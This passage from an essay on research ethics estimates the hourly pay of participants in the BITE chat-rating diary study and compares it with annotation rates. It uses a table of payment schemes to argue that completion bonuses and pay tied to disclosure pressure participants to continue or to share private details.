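BITE's participants received $40, plus bonuses for consistent check-ins and substantial written answers, up to a total of $100. They attended an introductory call, rated their chats for two weeks, filled in a daily diary and gave an interview. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't report how long this took. If the call and the interview took 30 minutes each, the diary five minutes a day, and the ratings 40 minutes in total, each participant would have spent about three hours. That comes to roughly $14 an hour for the base payment and $35 for the maximum.

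Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, earned $28 to $90 an hour. The smartphone privacy study paid $15 for an average of 33 minutes, or about $27 an hour. BITE's base payment works out to at least $28 an hour only if the work took 86 minutes or less, and the diary alone could take 70. The maximum payment meets that rate for up to about three and a half hours of work. So BITE probably paid about as much as the low end of annotation work to people who earned most of the bonus, and much less to people who earned none. None of these figures includes the time people lose to interruptions.

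A bonus compensates people when it pays for extra work they have done, but it pressures them to continue if stopping means losing money they have largely earned. The table compares three ways of paying $100 for 14 days.

| Payment scheme | Lost by leaving after day 7 | Lost by leaving after day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal daily payments | $50 | $7 |
| $40 in daily payments and $60 for finishing | $80 | $63 |
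| Everything for finishing | $100 | $100 |

With equal payments, a participant who leaves gives up only the pay for work they haven't done. Under the second scheme, the last day is worth $63 for perhaps ten minutes of work. Participant 17 might want to stop when the separation begins, but would have a strong financial reason to keep recording it, especially if money is suddenly short. (BITE's paper doesn't say whether participants could earn part of a bonus, so its scheme may have been milder than this.)

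A study of change over time needs people to stay, and large completion bonuses can help keep them. But people who stay only for the money may answer carelessly. Small weekly bonuses that people keep once earned would reward persistence with less pressure.

Pay should also not depend on what people reveal. A bonus for substantial written answers is a reasonable way to discourage one-word replies, but participants may conclude that more personal answers earn more. The safest rule is to pay the same for a rating whether or not the participant shares its tags, and to pay for requests they open but decline. Otherwise, participant 17 would lose money by keeping the hospital visit private.
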